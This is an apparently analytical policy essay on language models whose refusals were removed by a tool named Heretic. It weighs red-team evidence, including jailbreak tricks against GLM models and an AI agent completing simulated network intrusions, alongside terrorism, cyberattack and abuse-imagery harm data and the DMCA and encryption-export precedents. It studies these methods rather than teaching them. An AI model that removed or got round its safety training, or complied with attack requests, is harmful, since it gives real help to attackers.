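Stripped models answer requests that other models refuse, but it is much harder to tell whether anyone has suffered as a result. People on both sides tend to offer evidence for one claim as if it proved another. Tests can measure compliance (whether a model answers) and uplift (how much the answer adds). An incident is a real crime or attack in which somebody used a model. The marginal effect is the harm that would not have happened without the stripped model, given the available substitutes, and it is the most harm that restricting stripping tools could prevent.

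Suppose a man uses a stripped model to plan a burglary and then commits it. An ordinary model might have answered the same questions if he hadn't mentioned the burglary. In that case, stripping added nothing to the harm, even though a newspaper could accurately report that the burglar had used a stripped model.

### How much stripping adds to compliance

Tech Against Terrorism's pilot of July 2026 is the most useful test of compliance with harmful requests because it included both stripped and ordinary models. Of its 27 models, 23 had open weights, including the two stripped models, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. The results for the other models matter just as much, since about a third of the nearly 2,500 responses offered more practical help with weapons or mass-casualty attacks than a search engine could have.

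The two stripped models out of 27 can't account for that alone. If every model received the same number of requests, those two produced about 7 percent of the responses. Even if all of those were helpful, more than a quarter of the ordinary models' responses must have been helpful too.

Stripping could make more difference on some subjects than on others. The models refused around 80 percent of requests about explosives, so a stripping tool could remove many refusals. They already complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security, meaning how a group avoids detection, and with a similar share of requests about planning with AI agents, so stripping could affect at most the remaining third. Hadley attributes the difference to developers building their safeguards around the questions they expected people to ask.

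The pilot probably overstates the practical gap between stripped and ordinary models, because a real user who met a refusal would try again or give a different reason for asking. Persistence would get more answers from ordinary models but hardly any more from a stripped model that already answers almost everything. Tech Against Terrorism compared the stripped models with their standard counterparts, but Hadley's article gives no separate figures for the standard models. Those figures would have been the cleanest measure of what stripping added.

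A malicious person can also choose which model to use. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, was among the safest in the pilot, so stripping it would presumably change its behaviour a lot. That matters little to someone who can download an equally capable model that refuses less. A stripped model should therefore be compared with the most compliant unstripped model of similar ability, because comparing it with the average of all models would overstate the harm that stripping adds.

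### Models that hardly refuse to begin with

In cybersecurity, the most compliant ordinary model, GLM-5.3, is also one of the most capable. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards with simple tricks, which failed against Anthropic's own Claude models when their safeguards were on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but other testers have reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.3 and its predecessor.

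One of them is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's body for testing AI models. In September it described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. CAISI's earlier *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives more detail on when such a model refuses. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, as any well-equipped user could. It gave the model 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. These tricks often made its answers less detailed.

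CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that required it to build working exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws. The model had up to 300 turns per task and never refused. The safeguards seem to have responded to stated harmful intent, and these requests didn't state any. An attacker doesn't need to explain what an exploit is for, so stripping GLM-5.2 would help him little on tasks like these.

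The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar result from SaferAI, a nonprofit. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cyber or in dual-use biology, which is research that could serve medicine or weapons. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested the official version of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once. In those three, it moved between machines in a simulated network and extracted the target data. Irregular called this the strongest result it had seen from an open-weight model.

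These results fit poorly with Z.ai's description of its product. According to Baptista and Chen's report on the launch, Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring can protect the service that Z.ai runs itself, but someone who runs the weights on another computer can leave out both systems, so that the training is the only safeguard left.

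Stripping may still matter for some kinds of misuse. GLM-5.2 declined some of CAISI's sensitive biology questions, though it answered more of them than American models did. CAISI did not test stripped models, and it warned that its results were a lower bound on misuse because people can remove refusals from open weights. Stripping would also matter more if developers trained the most capable open models to refuse more firmly. For now, someone who wants an open model's help to attack a computer network can usually get it without Heretic.

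### Whether the answers help anyone

A model can comply with a request and still be no use, because its answer may be wrong or may repeat what is on the first page of search results. Tech Against Terrorism tried to account for this by having an automated agent run equivalent web searches for each request and collect what a competent person could find in a similar time. Testers then graded how much the model's answer added to those results.

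By this measure, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public sources. Nine produced material that was accurate and specific enough to act on. Since two of the 27 were stripped, at least 13 of the 15 and at least seven of the nine still had their safety training.

The "at least one" threshold is easy to meet when each model answered about 90 requests on average, and it counts a model that helped once the same as one that helped every time. The comparison also depends on how good the automated searcher was. A grader can judge whether a text contains more than a set of web pages, but not whether a frightened or incompetent person could have used it.

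Hadley also argues that critics who make the search-engine objection imagine a single decisive piece of information and overlook how a model can help in small ways over a long conversation, by correcting a misunderstanding or encouraging someone who is having doubts. Such help is plausible, particularly for isolated people who are radicalising themselves, but his pilot could not test for it because each conversation consisted of one question and one answer.

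*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices carry out biology tasks in a real laboratory. Of the 153 participants, some could use AI models from mid-2025 and the rest had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

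That result is evidence against the idea that a chatbot turns a beginner into a competent biologist. Laboratory work takes manual skill and practice, which beginners may lack more than written advice. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The trial also wasn't designed to measure the effect of stripping, which would require giving one group an ordinary model and another group a stripped version of it. It provides little evidence about people with scientific training, who might get more out of a good answer because they can carry it out. The models it used are now old, and anyone can download a more capable one.

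Fraud and hacking need separate evidence. A novice who asks for a phishing email can send the result without learning any skill, so a model's failure to help in the laboratory doesn't show that it would fail to help here. But ordinary models and existing criminal services also offer plenty of help with fraud and hacking, so stripping might still add little.

### What the terrorism cases show

Tech Against Terrorism tracks real plots and attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. These figures don't show that unsafe AI caused the deaths, because a case qualifies if the attacker used AI to help, even if the attack would have gone ahead without it.

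Hadley doesn't say how many of the cases involved a stripped model. At least one well-known attack of this kind involved an ordinary closed model. Las Vegas police said that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in January 2025 had used ChatGPT while preparing. An attacker who can get what he wants from a commercial chatbot has no reason to look for a stripped model.

Even if none of the cases involved a stripped model, there are too few cases to rule out such models as a problem. By a standard statistical rule, stripped models could be involved in up to about 10 percent of plots and still appear in none of 30 independent cases. The real uncertainty is greater because the tracker's cases are not a random sample of plots.

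Another reason for caution is that arrests and prosecutions, as Hadley points out, come months or years after the conduct. Heretic had been popular for only about five months by July, so the tracker would contain few cases from when stripping was easy.

Investigators may also notice the use of commercial chatbots more easily than the use of stripped models, because the company may hold a suspect's conversations and can hand them over. A model running on a private computer leaves no record with a company, but it may leave files and saved conversations that police can find if they seize the machine and know what to look for. If stripped models had played a part in many plots, some evidence should eventually turn up in court.

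Some terrorism researchers doubt that AI will change terrorism much. Andrew Glazzard and colleagues argued in 2026 that AI does more to make terrorists efficient than to transform what they do, and that terrorists have tended to prefer technology that is cheap, accessible and easy to use. Hadley accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion. He says a stripped model on private hardware is that kind of technology, with the added advantage that no company monitors its use.

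Hadley is right about the privacy, which is probably the main thing a stripped model offers a terrorist. But an ordinary open-weight model is just as private when it runs on the same machine, and it answers many of the same questions. He also has in mind a stripped frontier model, while the cheap and simple option is a small, less capable one. A terrorist could use a larger model through an online service, but would then have to trust the operator with the conversations.

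### Cyberattacks after GLM-5.3

If capable models without effective safeguards cause a lot of harm, that harm should have become visible after the release of GLM-5.3. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who favours open models and co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, argued that it had not. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, dates his argument to 6 October 2026, when the weights had been public for more than a month and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.

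Lambert went further, writing that the people most worried about open weights had in effect made a testable prediction, and that it looked as if it would be proved wrong. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally published Claude Mythos Preview in April. He expected that there would have been more attacks as existing trends sped up, but no sudden jump in danger.

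Events soon made this view harder to maintain. Security researchers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people began to speak of "Black October", and hackers reportedly stole billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his position but admitted he was nervous about it. He also conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period in which the whole software industry would have to make expensive changes to how it works.

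*Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) puts Binance's loss at $6.34 billion by the end of November and lists breaches at several other companies, including the password manager 1Password. It compares the public's lack of interest to the first weeks of the Covid pandemic. It also lists a halt to flights caused by a router upgrade and an outage at the National Security Agency during another upgrade, both of which could have happened without a hacker.

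A bad few months for computer security don't show which models were responsible, if any were. Defenders account for part of the rise in reported flaws. Fasano and colleagues write that organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The statistics count flaws that defenders report and repair alongside those that attackers discover first, even though the repairs make software safer.

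Finding a flaw is also only one step in an attack. Lambert cites researchers at Epoch AI who used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. That is alarming, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the site before Firefox's developers fixed the flaw, and then find a use for the files.

Lambert's original point is some evidence against predictions of immediate and obvious disaster. It is much weaker evidence that GLM-5.3 has done no harm, because attackers don't usually announce which software they used and investigators may take months to work it out. Victims may never learn whether a model wrote the exploit used against them.

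Even a confirmed attack with GLM-5.3 would be limited evidence for restricting stripping tools, because the unmodified model refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios. Investigators would have to establish both that the attacker used a stripped copy and that the original would have refused. Without the second finding, the case would be about the release of capable models with weak safeguards, which a ban on Heretic would not affect.

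### Child abuse imagery, where the harm is easier to count

The evidence of harm is clearer for AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The images are themselves illegal in many countries, so investigators who find one have evidence of harm without tracing a later crime back to a conversation with a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) states that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making such images.

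The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to have it removed, has counted AI-generated examples since 2023. In October of that year it reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images within a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal under British law. AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse came later and increased faster, from 13 found in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025.

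Those figures show that people are using AI to produce this material in quantity, whereas no one has produced comparable evidence for stripped language models and terrorism. They are less reliable as a measure of the trend. The IWF can count only what its analysts find, which depends partly on where they look and how much time they have. One offender can produce thousands of images in a day, so the number of images may rise much faster than the number of offenders. The jump in videos also reflects better video models, regardless of whether anyone removed their safeguards.

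The marginal effect of modified image models is nevertheless likely to be substantial. Commercial image services can check requests and results and report users to the police, so offenders have a strong reason to prefer a model on their own computer. Before open-weight image models existed, hardly anyone could make realistic synthetic images of this kind at scale. A person could still use a commercial service with poor safeguards, so the marginal effect is smaller than the total count. But these substitutes are worse than those available to someone seeking help with a cyberattack.

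This evidence has limited bearing on Heretic, because Heretic works on language models and the imagery comes from image generators modified in other ways. The IWF's counts show that releasing modifiable weights can lead to serious, observable harm, and they support measures against image models adapted to produce such imagery. A legislature can't use them to estimate how many crimes it would prevent by restricting a tool that removes refusals from text models.

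Nobody has counted the harm from stripped language models, but that doesn't mean it is small, because it is harder to detect than illegal imagery. Analysts can find illegal images because they circulate, whereas a chatbot conversation stays on one computer, and any harm that follows usually looks like an ordinary fraud or assault.

### How to measure the marginal effect

Researchers could estimate the marginal effect by multiplying three separately measured quantities: the number of harmful incidents involving AI, the share in which the offender used a stripped model, and the share of those that would not have happened if the offender had been limited to the best available substitute. A fuller estimate would also count incidents that stripping made worse but did not cause.

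Suppose that a tenth of the tracker's 30 terrorism cases involved a stripped model and that a fifth of those depended on it. Stripping would then account for 30 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.6 of a case. If both shares were one half, it would account for 7.5 cases. Nobody has published either share, so the tracker can't show whether stripping hardly matters or accounts for a quarter of the plots.

A randomised trial could measure how much stripping a model helps people carry out dangerous tasks. One group would have only the internet, another would also have an ordinary open-weight model, and a third would have the internet and a stripped version of that model. All three would attempt harmless tasks that require the same skills as dangerous ones. The difference in results between the two groups with models would be the effect of stripping. People with the ordinary model should be free to rephrase their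 questions and switch to other ordinary models, since real offenders can do both.

Such a trial would have to be large. If 6 percent of people succeeded with the ordinary model, roughly the rate in the biology trial, researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling to 12 percent. A trial with three groups would need more than 1,000 people, about seven times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A trial with easier tasks could be smaller. If half the people succeeded with the ordinary model, about 170 in each group would be enough to detect a rise to 65 percent.

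A trial of this kind would still not show how often real offenders use stripped models. To find out, police could routinely record whether a computer seized in a serious case contained a stripped model and whether the owner had used it in connection with the crime. Researchers working under secure conditions could then put the offender's questions, with a few natural rewordings, to the original model, other ordinary models and a search engine. The stripped model might have made a difference where it was the only one to give a useful answer.

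This method would tend to overstate the marginal effect, because an offender who met a refusal might have found another way or managed without the answer. A low result would therefore be the most informative. If ordinary models answered nearly everything offenders had asked, a restriction on stripping would prevent little in cases like those.

If a large host removed stripped language models on a known date, researchers could also check whether the share of seized computers containing such models fell afterward. They could then compare trends in crimes that seem to depend on stripped models with trends in similar crimes that don't. Simply comparing crime before and after the removal would not be enough, because models of every kind are improving quickly. Offenders might also keep their old copies or move to another host, so researchers would need to track the results long enough to see whether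 any drop lasted.

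## Anti-circumvention law and what it did

Nobody has measured how much harm a ban on tools that remove safety training would prevent, but the United States has had a comparable ban for more than 25 years. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, outlaws tools for breaking the digital locks on films, music, books and software. Anyone who wants to outlaw Heretic can look at what happened to the people who wrote and published those tools and at how much copying the law prevented.

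### A ban on acts and a ban on tools

Section 1201 of the DMCA, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* sets out in full, first prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. Lawyers call such a measure an access control. The Copyright Office's examples of circumvention are decrypting a Blu-ray disc to play it on an unauthorised device and bypassing the password on a music streaming service.

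The law separately prohibits trafficking in circumvention tools. Trafficking includes making a tool, offering it to the public or providing it, so a programmer who gives one away on a website is trafficking. A parallel rule covers tools that defeat copy controls, which let a person open a work but not copy it. Congress did not prohibit the act of circumventing a copy control, because ordinary copyright law already covers any copying that follows.

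A tool is illegal if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its maker primarily designed or produced it to circumvent a protection
- it has only limited commercially significant purpose or use other than circumvention
- the person supplying it markets it for circumvention, or knowingly works with someone who does.

An ordinary laptop meets none of these conditions, even though people use laptops to copy films. A program that only decrypts DVDs meets at least the first, whatever its users intend.

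A copyright owner doesn't have to show that anyone used the tool to infringe copyright. The owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each violation instead of proving a financial loss. Someone who breaks the law wilfully and for commercial or financial gain can go to prison for up to five years for a first offence.

### What happened to publishers and researchers

Film studios encrypted DVDs with a system called CSS and gave the keys only to licensed makers of players. In 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and people he had met online released DeCSS, a program that decrypted the discs. Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, posted the code on its website with an article about it, and eight studios sued him.

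In 2000, a federal court in New York ordered Corley to remove the code and to stop knowingly linking to other sites that offered it, although nobody had accused him of copying a film. An appeals court upheld the order in 2001 in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. It accepted that code can be protected speech, but held that Congress could still restrict what this code did.

The defence had also argued that CSS couldn't "effectively" control access because it was so easy to break. The trial judge rejected this, reasoning that a measure is effective if it works in the way the statute describes, even if it is weak. Trained refusals are easy to remove too, but on his reading that alone would not put them outside section 1201.

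In 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a music industry group, challenged the public to remove watermarks hidden in some recordings. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his team did so and passed up the prize money so that they could publish. Shortly before they were due to present their paper in April 2001, a recording industry lawyer warned them by letter that publication could expose them to legal action under the DMCA, and they withdrew the paper. They then went to court. The industry said it had never intended to sue, and the team presented the paper that August.

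FBI agents arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, in Las Vegas in July 2001, just after he had given a conference talk on the weaknesses of Adobe's electronic books. His employer, the Moscow company ElcomSoft, sold a program, legal in Russia, that removed the restrictions on those books. Adobe had complained to the FBI but dropped its support for the prosecution within days, after protests. Sklyarov spent about three weeks in custody and couldn't go home until December.

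Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges against Sklyarov and tried ElcomSoft instead. In December 2002 a jury acquitted the company. Jurors told reporters that they thought the program was illegal but weren't convinced that ElcomSoft had meant to break the law. The wilfulness requirement protected ElcomSoft, which had sold the tool openly, but it hadn't kept Sklyarov out of jail.

The Sony BMG case shows most clearly how a rule about copying can make other people less safe. In 2005 the record company sold music CDs that installed copy-protection software on customers' computers. Some of this software used a rootkit, a technique for hiding programs from the computer's owner, and malicious programs could use it to hide too. Alex Halderman, a graduate student who worked with Felten, found security problems in Sony BMG's discs but spent several weeks consulting lawyers before publishing. In the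 meantime, another researcher, Mark Russinovich, revealed the rootkit. Halderman had reason to be careful, because in 2003 a CD copy-protection company had briefly threatened to sue him for pointing out that holding down the Shift key defeated its product.

The Felten and Halderman cases are famous because they were unusual, so they are poor evidence of how often the law stopped research. Surveys of researchers are a better guide to how common fear of the law is. But nobody in either case was running a piracy business, and a threatening letter, or the memory of one, still delayed Felten by about four months and Halderman by a few weeks.

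Companies have since used section 1201 for purposes that have little to do with pirated films. Reddit sued the search company SerpAPI and the AI company Perplexity over the automated collection of Reddit posts from Google's results, and Google sued over the same practice. In July 2026 a judge dismissed Google's case but allowed it to refile, according to a post on Techdirt's *dmca 1201* page. Stoltz (2026), in *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge*, objects that researchers and journalists need tools to make sense of the huge amount of material online. Stoltz writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns against section 1201, but the lawsuits are real. AI companies might make similar use of a law that let them sue over removed safety training, particularly if it protected every refusal they chose to train.

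### Little evidence that the tool ban reduced copying

The evidence that the tool ban reduced copying is weak. The ban took effect in 1998, and the file-sharing service Napster appeared the following year, just as fast internet connections were spreading. Copying rose enormously, but it might have risen more without the ban. The law applied to the whole country at once, so researchers have no group of Americans outside the ban to use for comparison.

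Corley's case gives some idea of what an order against one publisher can do. By the time he lost, DeCSS was on many other websites. Opponents of the ruling printed the code on T-shirts and rewrote it as a poem. Free software that decrypts DVDs has remained easy to find since, including a library commonly used with the popular video player VLC.

The ban did work against companies that sold copying software openly. 321 Studios sold the popular program DVD X Copy until courts ordered it to stop in 2004, and the company closed that year. In 2009 a court blocked RealNetworks from selling RealDVD, which saved films to a computer's hard disk. Both companies had offices and assets to lose. Some of their customers probably gave up copying DVDs because they didn't want to look for free software, but others will have found it in a few minutes.

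Music provides similar evidence. By 2009 the major record companies had agreed to sell downloads without copy protection through Apple's iTunes Store. Their commercial decision doesn't prove that the tool ban had failed, but they would hardly have made it if copy protection and the law behind it had been keeping piracy under control. Cheap legal streaming later gave people less reason to copy music, which makes it still harder to credit section 1201 with any decline in piracy.

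### Exemptions for acts but not for tools

Congress knew that people might need to break digital locks for lawful reasons, so it wrote permanent exemptions into section 1201, including for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing. It also told the Librarian of Congress to consider temporary exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that petitioners seeking an exemption must show that the ban on circumvention is probably hurting their ability to use a type of work lawfully, or probably will in the next three years. Inconvenience or speculative fear isn't enough. Even so, the number of exemptions has grown from two in 2000 to more than two dozen in 2024. People may now break digital locks to repair a tractor or to caption a film for a deaf student.

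Security researchers have had a general temporary exemption since the mid-2010s. It covers good-faith testing on a lawfully acquired device or with the permission of the computer's owner. Researchers must design their work to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to make such devices safer. Halderman and others asked for broader protection in the 2021 round. GitHub backed them in *FUD chills* (2021), complaining that ambiguous rules and possible criminal liability were discouraging useful work.

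But the Librarian can exempt only the act of circumvention. A researcher with an exemption may break a lock, but anyone who supplies the program can still violate the tool ban. Exemptions therefore most benefit people who can write their own tools. A farmer may be allowed to unlock a tractor but have nowhere to buy the software lawfully. Some of the permanent exemptions do cover tools, but with conditions. The exemption for encryption research, for example, considers whether the researcher has suitable training or employment, which favours a professor over a hobbyist.

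The Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green and the engineer Andrew Huang challenged this arrangement in court in 2016, with the EFF's help. Green wanted to publish a book, including code, about breaking security systems. Huang wanted to sell a device that would let people edit and combine protected video. They argued that section 1201 violated the constitutional right to free speech.

A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Green and Huang twice in *Green v. Department of Justice*. In 2022 it declined to protect Huang's device while the case continued, because the device could also have helped people pirate video. It saw no need to protect Green from prosecution, because the government had conceded that his book would not break the tool ban. In 2024 the court rejected the broader claim that section 1201 was unconstitutional on its face. American courts have let the tool ban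 stand even where a tool has lawful uses, although the concession about Green's book suggests that the government would rather not test the ban against an academic book.

### The AI research exemption that the Copyright Office refused

In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. Security companies and academic researchers supported him and wanted it to cover "trustworthiness" research more generally, including research on discrimination, sexual imagery and other harmful output. The Justice Department and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of this research. One opponent, the organisation that licenses the old DVD encryption system CSS, worried that an exemption for AI could extend to disc players with AI inside them.

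The Register, Shira Perlmutter, agreed that the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright, but she recommended refusing the exemption because section 1201 wasn't preventing the research. The researchers were mostly testing models such as ChatGPT that run on a company's own computers, and an exemption from copyright law would not have stopped the company from closing their accounts for breaking its terms.

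For example, researchers in one study that supporters cited left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main experiment because repeated attempts to get round its safeguards led to suspended accounts. They didn't mention section 1201. Supporters also said that the law had a chilling effect, but they named no project that anyone had abandoned because of it. The U.S. Copyright Office didn't require a threatened lawsuit as proof of this effect, but because it doubted that a lawsuit would succeed, it gave weight to the lack of any concrete example.

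That doubt is the most useful part of the decision. The Register considered three kinds of safeguard: filters that check requests and answers, hidden instructions added to a user's prompt, and the training that teaches a model to refuse. In her view, none of them effectively controls access to a work, because none requires the user to supply a key or go through an authorised process. A nearly endless variety of prompts will get an answer without either. She also considered retraining that weakens a model's refusals, and concluded that the original safety training was "unlikely to be an effective control".

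NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Register has to consult, took a somewhat different position in *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024). It supported the exemption. It agreed with the Register about account bans and limits on the number of requests, but thought that tricking a model into revealing its hidden instructions would circumvent an access control. That reading is plausible because those instructions are an existing text that the company is trying to keep secret, but it has little bearing on a model's refusal to explain a poison.

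Supporters took some comfort from the reasoning, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that the researchers still have no safe harbour (a rule that protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions). Breaking encryption to study an AI system for bias probably remains illegal, and the researchers could also face claims under anti-hacking law. The Register's opinion also doesn't bind judges.

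She encouraged AI researchers to try again if they could show that section 1201 was the obstacle. Petitions for the next round were due on 24 August 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* includes a request to keep the security research exemption. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which must go through the full process again because of opposition. The office has sorted the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes, including the one for medical device repair. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence and opponents until 22 February 2027, with replies due a month later. The renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

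### Why section 1201 probably doesn't cover Heretic

If Meta sued Weidmann because Heretic removes Llama's refusals, the three-part test would probably favor Meta. He designed the program to remove refusals, it has little other purpose, and its description tells people what it is for. Any one of these would be enough to make him liable if section 1201 covered trained refusals, but it probably doesn't, for several reasons.

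A model's weights may not be a copyrighted work. American copyright requires a human author, and an automated process sets the weights. Developers can argue that their choices about data and training make the weights their own creation, but the Copyright Office noted in 2024 that the question was unsettled.

Even if Meta owns a copyright in the weights, refusals don't control access to them, because anyone who has downloaded Llama can open, copy and run the whole file. An appeals court considered a similar claim in *Lexmark v. Static Control* in 2004. Lexmark's printers ran a check that rejected other companies' toner cartridges, and Lexmark argued that this check controlled access to the software in the printer. The court disagreed, because anyone who bought the printer could read the software straight from its memory. It compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house whose front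 door has no lock.

The statute also describes an access control as something that requires "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. A DVD player supplies a key that the studios have licensed. No authorised key turns off Llama's refusals, and a user may get an answer from the model as Meta released it by rewording a request. Finally, an act is circumvention only if it is done without the copyright owner's authority, and many open-weight licences allow people to modify the model.

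Meta's lawyers could try a cleverer argument based on *MDY v. Blizzard*, which another appeals court decided in 2010. MDY sold a program that played Blizzard's online game *World of Warcraft* automatically while evading Blizzard's cheat-detection software. The court agreed that the detection software didn't control access to the game's code, which was already on each player's computer. But the software did control access to the live experience of playing on Blizzard's servers, and the court treated that experience as a protected work too. Meta might argue that a refused answer resembles the live game because a user can't reach it without defeating a safeguard.

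The comparison fails on ownership. Blizzard's artists and writers created the world that players entered, but an answer about poisons doesn't exist until the model generates it, and Meta is unlikely to own a copyright in it. Blizzard could also block a cheat from its servers, while Meta has no part in what happens on a Llama user's own computer.

Some models refuse to reproduce song lyrics or long passages from books, and the developer's case would be a little better for these refusals. They protect somebody's right to control copying, so a court might treat them as copy controls, and the definition of a copy control doesn't mention keys or authorised processes. A tool made specifically to remove these refusals could be at some risk. But Heretic removes refusals in general, and it would be hard to show that Weidmann primarily designed it for copying lyrics.

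The Register's opinion supports the same overall conclusion, though part of her reasoning is less convincing than the rest. She relied partly on research showing that harmless retraining can accidentally weaken refusals. But the judge in Corley's case had already held that a weak lock can count as an effective one, and the fragility of refusals is much the same objection. Her point about the missing key is stronger. By that reasoning, the answer could change if a developer encrypted part of a model and gave the key only to approved users, because a program that broke the encryption would look much more like DeCSS.

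### How far the comparison with DVDs goes

Congress could avoid all these difficulties by writing a new law about AI safety instead of stretching copyright. The DMCA would still be a useful precedent for what such a law might achieve, because stripped models spread much as pirated films do. Once one person has decrypted a film and shared it, everybody else can watch it without using DeCSS. Likewise, a few prolific Heretic users can supply stripped models to people who never run the tool. A tool ban that deterred nine out of ten people from stripping models might therefore leave almost as many available as before.

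A ban would probably do more against companies than against programs that people have already copied. Abliteration AI, a startup that sells access to a stripped model, is in roughly the same position as 321 Studios was. A court could order it to stop, and its paying customers would have to find another service or run a model themselves. Weidmann's program is closer to DeCSS, since an order against him would not remove existing copies.

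The two cases differ in who would enforce the law. Film studios lost money when people copied DVDs, so they paid lawyers to find and sue the people responsible. A developer that gives its weights away loses little when someone removes their safety training, and the victims of a later crime may never find out that a stripped model was involved. A public agency would probably have to enforce the law instead. It might do this better, since it would have less reason than a record company to threaten researchers, but it would need staff who could tell a research tool from a stripping tool.

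Copy locks and safety training also differ in how much a delay helps. A studio earns much of a film's revenue soon after release, so a lock that holds for a few weeks can pay for itself. Someone planning a poisoning can usually wait, so a delay does less to stop them. Delay would help more in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the time to repair their software. But the ban would have to slow down the first person to remove a new model's safety training, who may need only an hour or two.

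The stakes are also higher for AI, which is the best reply to the argument that DeCSS proves tool bans are pointless. Preventing one mass poisoning would be worth far more than preventing many copied films, so a ban that worked only occasionally could still be worthwhile. Its supporters would need evidence that it would prevent at least some attacks, and that evidence can't come from the history of section 1201.

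That history is more helpful on how to treat researchers. A legislature that banned stripping tools could include a permanent exemption for safety testing and let researchers share the tools as well as use them. Otherwise an evaluator might have permission to strip a model but no lawful way to get the software, and would have to wait up to three years to ask for a change.

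## Encryption export controls and the status of code as speech

The United States has also restricted software through its export laws, which treated strong encryption as a weapon until the late 1990s and required a licence to send it abroad. Programmers challenged the rules in court, and their cases, along with *Universal v. Corley*, are the main American authorities on whether publishing code counts as speech. A law against publishing Heretic would have to survive the same kind of challenge.

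### Encryption on the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The State Department kept a list of munitions that nobody could export without permission. Judge Richey (1996) writes in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* that the list covered tanks, body armour and radar, as well as software capable of "maintaining secrecy or confidentiality". The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, argued that the spread of such software would help foreign targets hide information from the United States.

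Weak encryption was easier to export. From 1992 the government quickly approved some mass-market products with keys of up to 40 bits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion. That was too few to be secure by 1995, when Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found a key in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, and Americans could buy products with 128-bit keys. Companies such as Netscape therefore made a strong version for American customers and a weak one for export. The weak version also used shorter keys, usually 512 bits, for the separate step in which two computers set up a secure connection.

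The controls also applied to individuals who gave software away. The State Department exempted technical information that was already public, but it didn't extend this exemption to encryption software. A programmer who put a free encryption program on the internet, where foreigners could download it, might therefore be exporting a munition.

Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon reached users abroad. The Customs Service opened a criminal investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped it in January 1996 without charging him or giving a reason. No court decided whether he had broken the law. PGP kept spreading during the three years he was at risk of prison. In 1995 MIT Press published its source code as a book, which people could lawfully export and then scan or type into a computer.

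### Karn and the floppy disk

In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included source code for several encryption methods. The department said the book was outside its control. When Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, the department classed it as a defence article. In *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000), he mocked this distinction between paper and disk, since foreigners could type in the printed code.

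Karn sued and lost in March 1996. Judge Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the code. But he found the restriction content-neutral, because the government objected to what the disk could do rather than to the ideas on it. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral restrictions, which must serve an important government interest and limit speech no more than that interest requires.

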